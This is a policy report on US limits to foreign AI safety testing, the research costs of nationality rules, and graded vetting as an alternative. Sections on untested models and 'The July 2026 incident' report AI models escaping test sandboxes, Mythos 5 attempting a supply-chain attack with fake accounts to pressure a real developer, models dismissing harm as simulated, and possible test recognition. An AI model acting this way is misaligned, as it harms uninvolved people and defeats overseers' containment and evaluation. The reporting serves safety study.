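It is less clear when the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, and AISI published its results two weeks later. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows that AISI had a version of the model with its cyber safeguards disabled, so OpenAI was cooperating. But a dozen 15-hour runs fit easily into two weeks, so AISI could have done them all after the launch.

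### What went untested

Mythos 5.1 was released 41 days before the October announcement and 69 days before Mythos 5.2, which AISI did test. Neither figure shows whether or when AISI received Mythos 5.1. If AISI also missed the models released on September 22, that gap had lasted 20 days by the announcement.

AISI could not have filled the gap by testing the public version, because the cyber results would mostly have reflected an older model. Like Fable 5, Fable 5.1 usually passes requests about hacking to Claude Opus 4.8, so according to Anthropic it performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

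Other outside companies tested Fable 5.1's safeguards thoroughly. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to put 200 harmful or borderline questions to the model and got useful information on two.

The published tests of Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off are narrower. Anthropic reported four cyber evaluations, all of which measured how well the model found or exploited flaws in individual programs. In one, it wrote 245 working exploits for Firefox's JavaScript engine in 250 attempts. None of the four evaluations required the model to work its way through a whole network, as AISI's ranges do.

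This matters because Anthropic's higher category of cyber risk is for models that can carry out entire operations on their own. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in the lower category but said it was getting closer to the higher one. A cyber range is one of the most direct ways to check that judgement. CAISI or another American tester may have run a similar test without publishing it.

Nobody has shown that a dangerous flaw went unnoticed because AISI was absent. The best candidate is Mythos 5.1's tendency to leave its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it during tests. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and most could be solved only by escaping it. Mythos 5.1 used passwords or files from outside in 21 percent of scenarios, against 39 percent for Mythos 5 and 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2. AISI had dealt with this kind of behaviour in Mythos 5 and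 might have looked for it in Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic knew about the problem too. Its September system card disclosed that Mythos 5.1 had used a sandbox flaw to read outside files during a partner's test, an incident Anthropic rated low in severity.

AISI could still find out what it missed by running its usual tests on Mythos 5.1 and comparing the results with Anthropic's card. At the median price of a GPT-6.2 Astra run, 12 attempts at Zero Energy would cost about $2,000. Finding a serious flaw missing from the card would be the first good evidence of harm from the gap. If AISI found nothing new, the argument for a second tester would be a little weaker.

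### Europe and South Korea

The EU waited longer than Britain for a less capable model. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks. Anthropic had released the model about three months earlier, and Mythos 5.1 was already out. Bloomberg reported at the time that ENISA still had no access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web. Testing an older model helps an agency prepare, since attackers may soon have something equally good. But Mythos 5's first customers had already had it for months, so ENISA's findings came too late to influence the release.

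Kim Myuhng-joo, who heads South Korea's AI Safety Institute, said in July that the US restrictions on Mythos had unsettled his counterparts in other countries. Delegates at a meeting in Seoul wanted the US government to share relevant information before it took similar action (Yoo (2026), in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*). Kim also worried that tighter American and Chinese controls would leave other countries at a strategic disadvantage. Washington would give up much less by providing advance notice than by providing advance access, because an institute can plan around a two-week interruption without seeing the model.

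### The case for testing at home first

The White House said it wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared new models with partners. A model that is very good at finding software flaws is dangerous to every network with unrepaired flaws, so the US government can reasonably want a head start on repairing its own. That work is substantial, since two government pilot projects in Britain used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities.

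That British figure also weakens the argument, because Britain has the same need. While American agencies have a model to themselves, British officials can't use it to check their own systems. Many of the repairs, such as a fix to Firefox, would protect users in both countries anyway. A head start makes the most sense for flaws in systems that only the US government runs.

The head start also has to come before the public release. Once a developer has launched a model worldwide, a determined attacker can start trying to break its safeguards, so withholding it from AISI protects very little. AISI would still gain a version without safeguards, which the public lacks, so the government could ask to delay only that version.

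American officials also argue from ownership. These are American companies, one told Politico, so the American government should see their models first.

 

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change thinks this view will last. He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British-led network of institutes relying on early access can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Ownership explains why the US government can get access first, but it doesn't show that anyone is safer when AISI has no early access.

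The third argument is that each additional tester could leak something. This is true, and AISI often works with safeguards switched off. But about 200 firms could already use the first Mythos model by June, so one more government institute probably added little to the number of people who could leak something.

The British government replied that the risks "do not stop at national borders and no country can tackle them alone". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the exclusion a worrying precedent and said that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, sending models only to CAISI leaves all the testing to the institute with less capacity.

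A short American head start would matter little if AISI still had time to test the model before its release. Twelve runs of Zero Energy of median length would take about seven and a half days one after another, and less in parallel. If a developer gave governments access three weeks before release and CAISI worked alone for the first two, AISI could still finish its cyber tests, though it would have little time to study the results or help fix any problems.

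Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued instead that an institute relying on voluntary access lacks enforcement power and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Britain could require tests before a model goes on sale there, but if Washington ordered the developer not to comply, it might choose not to sell the model in Britain.

### The July 2026 incident

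In July 2026, during one of AISI's own cyber evaluations, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. Its targets were real people with no part in the test, according to Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve the code.

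AISI's researchers then recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to believe that nothing is real.

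Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The cause may be better training, or the models may have become better at recognizing tests. Mythos 5.2 makes this harder to settle because it voiced suspicions of being tested more often than other recent Claude models.

A developer could reasonably want stronger containment before giving AISI another powerful model. But Anthropic has not said this is why it is withholding Mythos 5.1, and the American official quoted by Politico did not mention it. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra only weeks after the incident.

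American testers have had containment failures too. Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. A tester's nationality is therefore a poor guide to whether its sandbox will hold. Nobody has published how many tests AISI or the American testers run, so these cases don't show that AISI is safer.

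For preventing accidents of this kind, containment matters more than the tester's country. Admitting only American testers would not have prevented the American incidents, but disconnecting the test network from the internet would have kept Mythos 5 away from the real developer. A government may still have good reason to care whom a tester works for when the risk is a deliberate leak. Even then, the reasons for keeping a model from AISI are much weaker than those for keeping it from a Chinese military laboratory, because Britain is a close American ally.

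### Which safety work gives away least

Even rivals can share some safety work. Bucknall and colleagues looked at four kinds of this work and asked whether each would advance AI generally, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm.

| Kind of work | Example | Main danger | How hard to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing a training run used | A partner hides a flaw that lets it cheat | Easier |
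| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Governments bend the standard to their own advantage | Easier |
| Infrastructure | Building a joint computing cluster | A partner misuses or tampers with it | Harder |
| Evaluations | Testing a model's ability to attack networks | Partners learn sensitive facts or techniques | Harder |

Verification can confirm a claim while revealing little else. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. An AI agreement could similarly let inspectors confirm the size of a training run without seeing the model. Bucknall and colleagues suggest making hidden flaws in the checking tools easier to find by developing the tools in the open and paying people who discover faults.

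Protocols are easier to share because they mostly contain what all the parties already know. For example, countries could agree on how to protect model weights while keeping the details of their own defences secret.

The last two categories are too broad to use as a rule. General testing software such as Inspect exposes little, and jointly written test questions carry limited risk. Joint testing of a model is far more sensitive because it can require privileged access to the model and the machines it runs on. AISI's cyber tests are among the more sensitive kind, so the US government has a real interest in how AISI conducts them.

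These judgements are based on reasoning about each kind of work, not on records of past leaks, so a government with better evidence might reach different ones. They also concern cooperation between rivals. If American and Chinese researchers could safely agree on a definition of an AI incident, so could American and British researchers, and a ban on sharing unreleased models would be no reason to stop them.

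## What the limits do to collaboration and the pace of research

Most users of shared computing are researchers, so a rule that bars some of them also affects the colleagues who relied on them, students deciding where to study, and how fast the field advances. No study seems to have measured these effects for a nationality rule on a shared AI cluster. The best evidence comes from similar disruptions: the American crackdown on scientists' ties to China after 2018, the boycott of German scientists after the First World War, and Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023.

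Economists usually study such shocks by comparing how outcomes changed for affected and unaffected people over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose scientists with Chinese partners published 4 papers a year before a crackdown and 3.9 after it, while similar scientists with partners elsewhere went from 4 to 4.2. Output fell by 0.1 papers a year for the scientists with Chinese partners and rose by 0.2 for the others, so the estimated effect is a loss of 0.3 papers a year.

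This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the crackdown. Researchers usually check that the groups moved together in earlier years, but that can't rule out a later event that hit one group harder, such as China's pandemic restrictions. The crackdown may also affect the comparison group. The estimate is too small if the crackdown frightens those scientists too, and too large if they pick up the grants that others lose, because their gain is then counted as part of the loss.

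### American scientists with ties to China

In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, asked universities to look into undisclosed foreign funding. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 US life scientists who had written a paper with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had worked with scientists in other foreign countries but not in China. After 2018 the scientists with Chinese ties published about 2 percent fewer life-science papers than expected from the comparison group, and their papers received about 10 percent fewer citations.

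The drop in citations is harder to interpret than the drop in papers, because Chinese scientists may simply have been citing their American colleagues less. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues found in *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024) that scientists in China did cite American research less after 2016. But Jia and colleagues got similar results using journal rankings, which depend much less on who cites a particular paper, so at least some of the decline in quality is probably real.

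Very few of these scientists were under investigation. By July 2021, the disclosed NIH cases involved 214 people, equal to about 0.6 percent of the 35,140. Even if all 214 had stopped publishing, the group's output would have fallen by only about 0.6 percent, unless they were unusually productive. Most of the loss must therefore have come from people nobody had accused of anything. In interviews with Jia and colleagues, 12 scientists described losing grants, having fewer Chinese students and collaborators, and avoiding new projects with Chinese institutions.

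This kind of caution could easily spread to shared computing. If a facility bars people tied to certain Chinese institutions, an American project leader may avoid all Chinese colleagues, including those still eligible. In a 2026 experiment described in Stanford SCCEI's *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science*, researchers asked people to judge otherwise identical projects with a partner in either China or Germany. Among 1,249 American policymakers and foreign policy experts, 68 percent unconditionally supported the German version and 28 percent the Chinese one. The gap was smaller among scientists, but it persisted even among those who had worked with Chinese partners.

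Scientists also changed what they studied. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,926 US scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues with 13,685 who had worked only with partners from other foreign countries. After 2018, the scientists with Chinese ties received 17.5 percent less federal funding a year than expected based on the comparison group, and they moved further from their usual topics. By the end of 2021, 8 percent of them had stopped publishing, compared with 5 percent of the comparison group.

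When one scientist fails to win a federal grant, the money usually goes to another, who may be in the comparison group. The 17.5 percent is therefore a fair measure of what these scientists lost relative to their peers, but it probably overstates the loss to American science. Changing topics protected many of them from losing money, but not those in the most sensitive fields, which included digital hardware and electronics. An AI chip designer may find it harder to switch to a safe subject than a soil scientist would.

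Flynn and colleagues looked at ethnicity instead of past collaborations, using names to guess which of 273,316 US-based scientists were ethnically Chinese. Those scientists became 8 to 11 percent less productive after 2016, relative to similar colleagues, and 10 percent more likely to stop publishing. The decline began before the China Initiative and also affected probable Chinese Americans and people with no professional ties to China. Flynn and colleagues conclude that perceived hostility mattered more than any formal policy. If so, a carefully drafted access rule might do little additional harm, but announcing it as a defence against Chinese scientists could do much more.

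These results allow a rough estimate of what colleagues lose. At the example facility, a nationality rule excludes 247 harmless users. Suppose half of their research continues on other machines, and each excluded user has four colleagues who keep their accounts. If each person's research is worth $100,000 a year, the excluded users lose about $12.4 million of work a year. Their 988 colleagues lose another $2.1 million if their output falls by 2.1 percent, as the number of papers did in the NIH study, or about $10 million if it falls by 10.1 percent, as citations did. The colleagues' losses could be close to zero, because a professor whose student loses an account may run the student's jobs herself.

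### Chinese scientists who lost American partners

*Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) studied the same crackdown's effect on researchers in China. It compared 23,662 who had relied heavily on American co-authors between 2008 and 2012, and had no European ones, with 17,858 who had relied heavily on Europeans and had no American ones. From 2018 to 2021, the researchers who had relied on Americans lost about 6 percent of their citations and 9 percent of their papers in top journals, relative to the others. Their total number of papers fell only slightly.

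They kept finding new co-authors as often as before, but the replacements had weaker publication records on average. The most productive researchers lost the most, as did those whose American partners had led the joint work. This suggests that counting replacement accounts on shared computers isn't enough to measure the loss. A Chinese group that loses time on an American machine may find another one quickly and still do worse if the new machine is slower or comes without the American colleague who knew how to use it.

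Flynn and colleagues found little or no decline among scientists in China. Their result and that of Aghion and colleagues may both be right because the two studies measured different losses. Flynn and colleagues compared scientists who had mostly cited American research with those who had mostly cited British research. Anyone can still read a published American paper, but a Chinese scientist whose American partner withdraws loses access to that person's ideas, skills and equipment. The effects of a lost partnership also take years to appear in journals, and Flynn and colleagues' data stop in 2019, while Aghion and colleagues could follow researchers until 2021.

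China's loss as a country is much less certain. Aghion and colleagues estimate that without the crackdown Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 instead of 60,000, and about 4 percent more papers of all kinds. They still call the national effect modest, because Chinese output kept growing quickly. The top-journal estimate deserves some caution, since it implies a proportionally larger loss for the whole country than the 9 percent they measured among researchers who depended heavily on Americans. They attribute the difference to collaboration with the United States, which fell about twice as steeply across China as in that group, many of whom kept their long-standing partners.

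Technical collaboration between the United States and China peaked in 2019, according to *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, an article from the Australian think tank ASPI. The United States was still China's largest research partner.

Losing an account at a shared facility would do a researcher less damage than losing a collaborator, if the two could keep working together. An American co-author can run the program and send back the results, unless the rule forbids that too. But some partnerships will end, and Britta Glennon, who co-wrote *Building a Wall Around Science*, told R&D World that research shows losing a collaborator reduces a scientist's productivity permanently. If she is right, a ban of a few months could have much longer-lasting effects.

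### The boycott after the First World War

The First World War split science into two camps. Journals arrived late or not at all, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and its allies. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measures the effect using papers from 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930. Citations to recent work from the other camp fell by about 85 percent relative to citations to domestic work. Citations to older foreign work did not fall similarly, which suggests that scientists were unaware of the new research rather than unwilling to cite it for political reasons.

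Iaria and colleagues tested whether this slowed research by comparing fields that had relied on the other camp's best work with fields that had relied on domestic work. American biochemists had relied on foreign research, and American biologists mostly on domestic research. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30 percent relative to the biologists'. In an article applying the study to restrictions on Chinese citizens, Iaria stressed that the boycott had harmed the whole international scientific community, not only its targets.

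The 30 percent figure is a poor guide to the harm of losing a supercomputer account, because a barred user can still read new papers on the day they appear, which a biochemist in 1916 could not. The study is more useful for showing who suffers most. Scientists who depended on the top 1 percent of research lost at least twice as much as those who depended on the top 3 or 5 percent, and above-median scientists lost far more in absolute terms than the rest. If computing works similarly, losing the newest chips would mainly hurt researchers at the front of the field, while someone who trains small models could switch to older machines with little loss.

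### Losing an AI tool for four weeks

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, then lifted the ban late that month. The ban is a closer parallel to the June 2026 order to Anthropic than anything that happened to American or Chinese scientists, because people suddenly lost an AI model but kept their jobs, colleagues and funding.

Economists have reached conflicting conclusions about how much harm Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT did. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, examined more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. In the first two business days of the ban, Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation were about 50 percent less likely to release new software than a comparison with users in other European countries implied. The effect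 then disappeared.

That headline figure still circulates, but Kreitmeir and Raschky have replaced the paper it came from with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). Using data on over 36,000 users, they compared four working days before the ban with four during it and found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced programmers did slightly more and better work without ChatGPT, perhaps because they no longer had to find and fix its mistakes, while experienced ones closed fewer reported problems.

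Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal over four months and did find an overall decline. Losing ChatGPT reduced Italian developers' output by 6.4 percent and their use of new programming languages by 8.4 percent. They also found that access increased novices' output the most, the opposite of what the shorter study suggests. The longer period makes their overall estimate more believable, since programmers can get through four days on work they have already planned.

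The 6.4 percent drop is an average over all developers, including those who never used ChatGPT. If only a quarter of them used it, and the ban did not affect the rest, output among users fell by about 26 percent. Programmers now rely on AI much more than they did in April 2023, so a complete ban would probably reduce output more today. The June 2026 order was much narrower, because Anthropic's older models kept working.

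Many Italians also got around the ban. On its first working day, searches for virtual private networks jumped by 52 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Over that week, the number of people using hard-to-block connections to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by nearly a tenth.

Scientists evaded a longer-lasting block in much the same way. OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China or Russia. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) trained software to recognise abstracts that ChatGPT had polished, partly by its frequent use of words such as "delve". They applied the software to about 340,000 preprints and estimated that authors had used ChatGPT in 12.6 percent of preprints by August 2023, with higher use in blocked countries than elsewhere.

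Part of the reason is that authors in those countries need more help with English. Bao and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still higher in the blocked ones. But polishing an abstract takes a minute on a borrowed account, while training a model can take thousands of GPU-hours, which are much harder to borrow unnoticed from a facility that knows its users.

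### Who comes to the United States, and who stays

A nationality rule could affect AI research most by changing where people choose to work. Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad as of July 2023. A rule based on citizenship would exclude far fewer, because many of them have become American citizens or permanent residents, and some are Americans who studied abroad.

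Just Security also cites figures from MacroPolo, a project that tracks AI researchers. Of those who published at leading AI conferences, 38 percent had done their undergraduate degrees in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. The article adds that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions. This looks too high, given how much leading research Chinese institutions publish. It also does not measure retention, because the remaining 28 percent includes both people who never left China and people who came to the United States and went home.

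Flynn and colleagues measured arrivals and retention separately, using CVs that scientists had posted online. Among 129,223 doctoral students in science and technology, ethnically Chinese students became 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an American university after 2016, relative to other students, a drop of 15 percent from the sample's average. The drop was larger among students from top universities. Among 50,890 graduates of American universities, the share of ethnically Chinese graduates whose first job was in the United States fell by 3.6 points, or about 4 percent, relative to others.

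Suppose 1,000 Chinese students used to start American doctorates each year and 83 percent of them stayed to work, the rate the National Science Foundation reported for Chinese graduates in 2012. The United States gained 830 scientists from each year's group. With 15 percent fewer arrivals and a stay rate 3.6 percentage points lower, it would gain about 675. Roughly four fifths of that loss comes from students who never arrived, so counting only the scientists who leave would miss most of the loss.

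These students mostly went to other English-speaking countries. Flynn and colleagues found no increase in the share enrolling in China, so countries such as Britain gained more from the American loss than did China, the rival the policies were aimed at. Their sample ends in 2019 and isn't fully representative, because scientists who post CVs tend to publish more than others.

Newer evidence about departures is limited, especially for AI. Jia and colleagues found signs that scientists with Chinese ties had become more likely to leave the United States after 2018. The Spokesman-Review reported a prominent recent case, the Harvard statistician Jun Liu, who took a chair at Tsinghua University in Beijing and said he could play a bigger role there. One professor's move doesn't establish a trend, but departures like his matter more than their number suggests because one country loses a researcher's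 work and the other gains it.

Access to computing could directly affect these choices. A student who learns that her nationality will bar her from the department's main cluster has a practical reason to choose Toronto, even if nobody is hostile to her. A rule that applied only to a few accounts with access to model weights wouldn't give most students that reason.

### China's own limits

China restricts its scientists' access to foreign tools and encourages them to rely less on foreign institutions. It limits the use of ChatGPT, which OpenAI also blocks in China, so a Chinese scientist who used it in 2023 often had to get around both restrictions. Baidu's Ernie Bot, the first major Chinese chatbot, did not open to the general public until the end of August 2023. Bao and colleagues found heavy use of ChatGPT in Chinese preprints before then, which suggests that China's restrictions were no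 more effective than OpenAI's.

In March 2020 the Chinese government stopped rewarding academics for publishing in international journals, according to Flynn and colleagues. That could have reduced the number of international papers by Chinese scientists even without an American crackdown. This is less of a problem for Aghion and colleagues' comparison, because both groups they compared worked in China under the new incentives.

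China's five-year plan for 2016 to 2020 included a separate programme for international scientific cooperation, but the two plans since have had no separate section on it, according to the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint. The institute cautions that this doesn't mean cooperation has become unimportant to Beijing. China also recruits scientists from abroad through schemes such as Thousand Talents and, more recently, Qiming, which has approached leading researchers with no Chinese ties. An American rule that makes foreign scientists feel unwelcome would therefore help Chinese recruiters.

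### Which country slows down

A government that restricts access to stay ahead of a rival cares about the gap between the two countries as well as its own pace of research. If a rule reduces research by 2 percent in the United States and 4 percent in China, both countries slow down but the American lead grows. If the percentages are reversed, the lead shrinks, which is the opposite of what the rule was meant to achieve.

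The evidence on the post-2018 crackdown doesn't settle which of these happened. Ethnically Chinese scientists made up 17 percent of the US-based scientists Flynn and colleagues studied. If they were about as productive as everyone else, an 8 to 11 percent loss among them reduced total American output by 1.4 to 1.9 percent. Aghion and colleagues estimate that China lost more, 4 percent of its papers, but Flynn and colleagues found roughly no loss there. Jia and colleagues found that the most exposed life-science fields grew more slowly in both countries.

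The US government could avoid some of the American loss by paying to replace the people it turns away. Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, argues that this would take major new spending on graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and laboratories, and sees limited evidence that it is happening at scale. Training Americans to replace foreign doctoral students would also take years, while a nationality rule takes effect immediately.

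The effect of a nationality limit depends on what it covers. Barring Chinese citizens from an academic supercomputer would hardly affect the leading AI models, because companies train those in their own or rented data centres. The leading developers could slow considerably, however, if their foreign staff were barred from those models. Officials floated that idea, but industry objections kept it out of the June 2026 executive order, according to reporting cited by Just Security.

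Limits can also encourage the excluded side to build substitutes. On July 16, 2026, two weeks after Anthropic restored Fable 5, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone would be able to download. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American assessment of its cyber abilities. In a simulated attack of 32 steps, on average the top American models completed 28.5 and Kimi K3 completed 17. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models finished it six or seven times.

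Moonshot must have started building Kimi K3 before the June order, since the work would have taken much longer than a month. But the order gave foreign companies a good reason to use the model, because no American official can switch off a model running on their own machines. They would accept a weaker model in exchange for a more reliable supply. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that most countries can go further and train leading models themselves, because the United States and China control about 90 percent of the necessary computing power. For Britain or South Korea, the realistic substitute for an American model may therefore be a Chinese one, which the US government does not want.

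### When delay is a benefit

People who think AI is advancing too quickly to be safe count some delay as a benefit. In their view, a rule that slows the leading developers by three months gives safety researchers and governments three more months to prepare. A cost-benefit analysis that treats all lost research as harm leaves this out.

However, a nationality rule may also slow safety research. Suppose developers are 24 months from a dangerous capability, and safety researchers need 24 months to find a way to control it. If a rule slows the developers by 5 percent and the safety researchers by 10 percent, the capability arrives after 25.3 months and the way to control it after 26.7. The world then spends 1.4 months with the capability and no way to control it. A ban on an academic cluster could easily have this effect, since university safety researchers depend on shared machines and the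 leading developers don't.

Slowing only one country may also let another catch up, which could push both to take more risks. Someone who wants slower AI development would usually do better with a limit on the size of training runs or a requirement to pass safety tests, applied regardless of researchers' citizenship. A nationality rule causes delay only where the excluded people were doing important work, which could just as well be safety work.

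### How well the findings apply to shared computing

| Shock | Measured effect | Confidence | Relevance to shared computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH investigations of US scientists (Jia and colleagues) | 2% fewer papers, 10% fewer citations | Fairly high for papers, medium for citations | Medium: colleagues may become as cautious, but the study covers life sciences |
| Tensions with China, effect on US funding (Li and colleagues) | 17.5% less federal money for scientists with Chinese ties | Medium: others may have received the grants | Medium: sensitive fields include digital hardware |
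| Tensions with China, effect on students (Flynn and colleagues) | 15% less likely to arrive, 4% less likely to stay | Medium: names are a proxy for ethnicity, and the data end in 2019 | High if a rule covers ordinary student accounts, low if it covers only a few sensitive ones |
| Loss of American co-authors in China (Aghion and colleagues) | 6% fewer citations, 9% fewer papers in top journals | Medium for individuals, low for the national total | Medium: a partner who keeps an account can still run jobs |
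| First World War and boycott (Iaria and colleagues) | About 30% lower output among US biochemists | Fairly high for that period | Low: barred users can still read new research |
| Italy's ChatGPT ban (Kreitmeir and Raschky; Bonabi and colleagues) | No clear overall effect in four days; 6.4% lower output over four weeks | Low: the studies disagree about novices | High for a sudden model shutdown, low for a supercomputer |
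| OpenAI's country blocks (Bao and colleagues) | More use of ChatGPT in blocked countries | Medium: need for help with English also differs | High for public chatbots, low for facilities that know their users |

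## Grading access by risk instead of excluding by country

Graded access is the main alternative to a nationality rule. The more harm a person could do with their access, the more thoroughly the operator checks them. The operator still turns some people away, but based on what they could access and whom they work for, regardless of nationality.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Sort the assets by how much harm someone could do with them.
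2. Sort the roles by which assets each can reach, counting shared folders and administrator rights as well as official duties.
3. Match the depth of vetting to the role.
4. Log what people do with their access.
5. Review the logs, the permissions and the people at set intervals, and withdraw access that nobody needs any more.

For outside testers, an operator can take much of the first two steps from *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI. The report maps six types of access, from asking a model questions to using the machines it runs on, against seven security risks. One risk is that access outlasts the test, which a facility can prevent by giving every account an end date. Google supported the project, and the report doesn't cover government regulators.

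The operator can grade access by quantity for people who only want computing time. KEI's *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute* proposes a quota on the computing that each user consumes over time. It contrasts running 100 GPUs for six months with running them for two days, which uses about one-ninetieth as much computing. An operator could approve the two-day job after a quick check and ask for an explanation of the six-month one. The proposal would also let operators set different limits for different nationalities, so a graded system can still depend on citizenship.

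### What goes into a technology control plan

American defence contractors, chip makers and universities have used technology control plans for decades to employ foreigners around controlled technology. In July 2026 Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel argued in Just Security that AI developers should adopt them too. BIS looks for six elements in a plan. The right-hand column gives examples of how each might apply at a model-testing facility.

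| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Management commitment | A named senior manager can refuse access or stop a test |
| Physical security | Only approved testers can enter the room where an unreleased model runs |
| Information security | Each account opens only the files and models its owner needs |
| Personnel screening | Testers go through closer checks than people who run ordinary jobs |
| Training | Staff learn that showing a colleague a screen can count as an export |
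| Self-evaluation | The facility audits its own permissions and reports what it finds |

Khawam and Schnabel want AI developers to log what employees ask internal models and how the models respond, because the responses can themselves be export-controlled. In other industries, logs record who opened which file. Logs of questions and responses would also help a company that needed to report a violation to the government.

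### How closely to check each person

Khawam and Schnabel propose three levels of vetting. For most employees, the company would check only their immigration status and whether they appear on a government list. People who query unreleased models, or run chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber tests, would also face a review of their foreign ties. The few who could move a model's weights or disable its safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire and face continuous checks. For them, the company would adapt the US government's security clearance guidelines, which cover foreign influence and financial trouble, among other things.

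The review of foreign ties comes from a test in US arms export rules for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries, including China. According to eCFR's *§ 126.18 Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, these contacts include regular travel to such a country, a home or business relationships there, a salary from there, and recent or continuing contact with its nationals. The rule does not bar anyone for nationality alone, but it presumes that an employee with substantive contacts in certain countries is a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise.

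The test applies to foreign companies that receive American defence items, so an AI developer in California could use it only as a template. The State Department introduced it in 2011, partly because its earlier requirements conflicted with other countries' human rights laws, according to Akin Gump's *New ITAR Exemption for Dual and Third Country National Employees* (2011). The test remains a fallback because, where local law allows, a foreign company can use a simpler exemption for employees who hold only the nationalities of NATO or EU members and a few other friendly countries.

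A stricter scheme appears in Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. This draft, from a non-profit task force, aims to protect the most advanced models against state operations with budgets of up to $1 billion. It puts every position at a developer on one of five levels:

- Everyone fills in a background form modelled on the one for government clearances, and the developer repeats its checks every 18 months at the bottom level and every 13 months at the top.
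- From level 3, staff report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs.
- From level 4, investigators interview them and their references, and staff give notice of travel.
- At level 5, staff also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving.

Only people at level 5 may enter the most sensitive rooms without an escort, and two of them must always be present. This would be far too strict for a university supercomputer, where thousands of people would have to complete a clearance-style form to run weather models. The draft also does not specify how to screen people who aren't US citizens to an equivalent standard, which is a serious gap because a nationality rule would exclude those same people.

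Graded vetting would treat the five invented applicants from earlier differently than a ban on Chinese citizens would. The Chinese doctoral student in Ohio would get an account for her own code after a quick check, and would face a closer one only if she asked to test unreleased models. The American who works for a listed Beijing institute would fail the list check immediately. The British government tester would go through the same review as an American doing the same job. The engineer in Toronto would fail only if the list check covered parent companies, so the check should include them. The American in Shanghai could run ordinary jobs, but living there would be a good reason not to let her hold model weights.

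### What vetting would cost the example facility

Suppose that 350 of the example facility's 5,000 users test unreleased models and 50 can move weights. These figures are all invented, and they include many more people with sensitive access than the 60 in the earlier comparison.

| Group | People | Hours of review each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 4,600 | 0.25 | 1,150 |
| Testers of unreleased models | 350 | 4 | 1,400 |
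| People able to move weights | 50 | 40 | 2,000 |
| All users | 5,000 | | 4,550 |

If an employee works 1,700 hours a year, the facility needs 2.7 full-time employees. Giving everyone the 40-hour check would take 200,000 hours, or about 118 employees.

The 50 people who can move weights make up 1 percent of users but take 44 percent of the vetting time. The operator should therefore cut permissions before it starts vetting. If 25 of the 50 don't need to move weights, making them ordinary testers saves 900 hours and leaves fewer people who could steal the weights.

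At $100 an hour, the vetting costs $455,000. The nationality rule in the earlier example shut out 247 harmless users, so vetting everyone is cheaper than losing those users' work if it is worth more than about $1,850 a year per person, which is very little for a working scientist.

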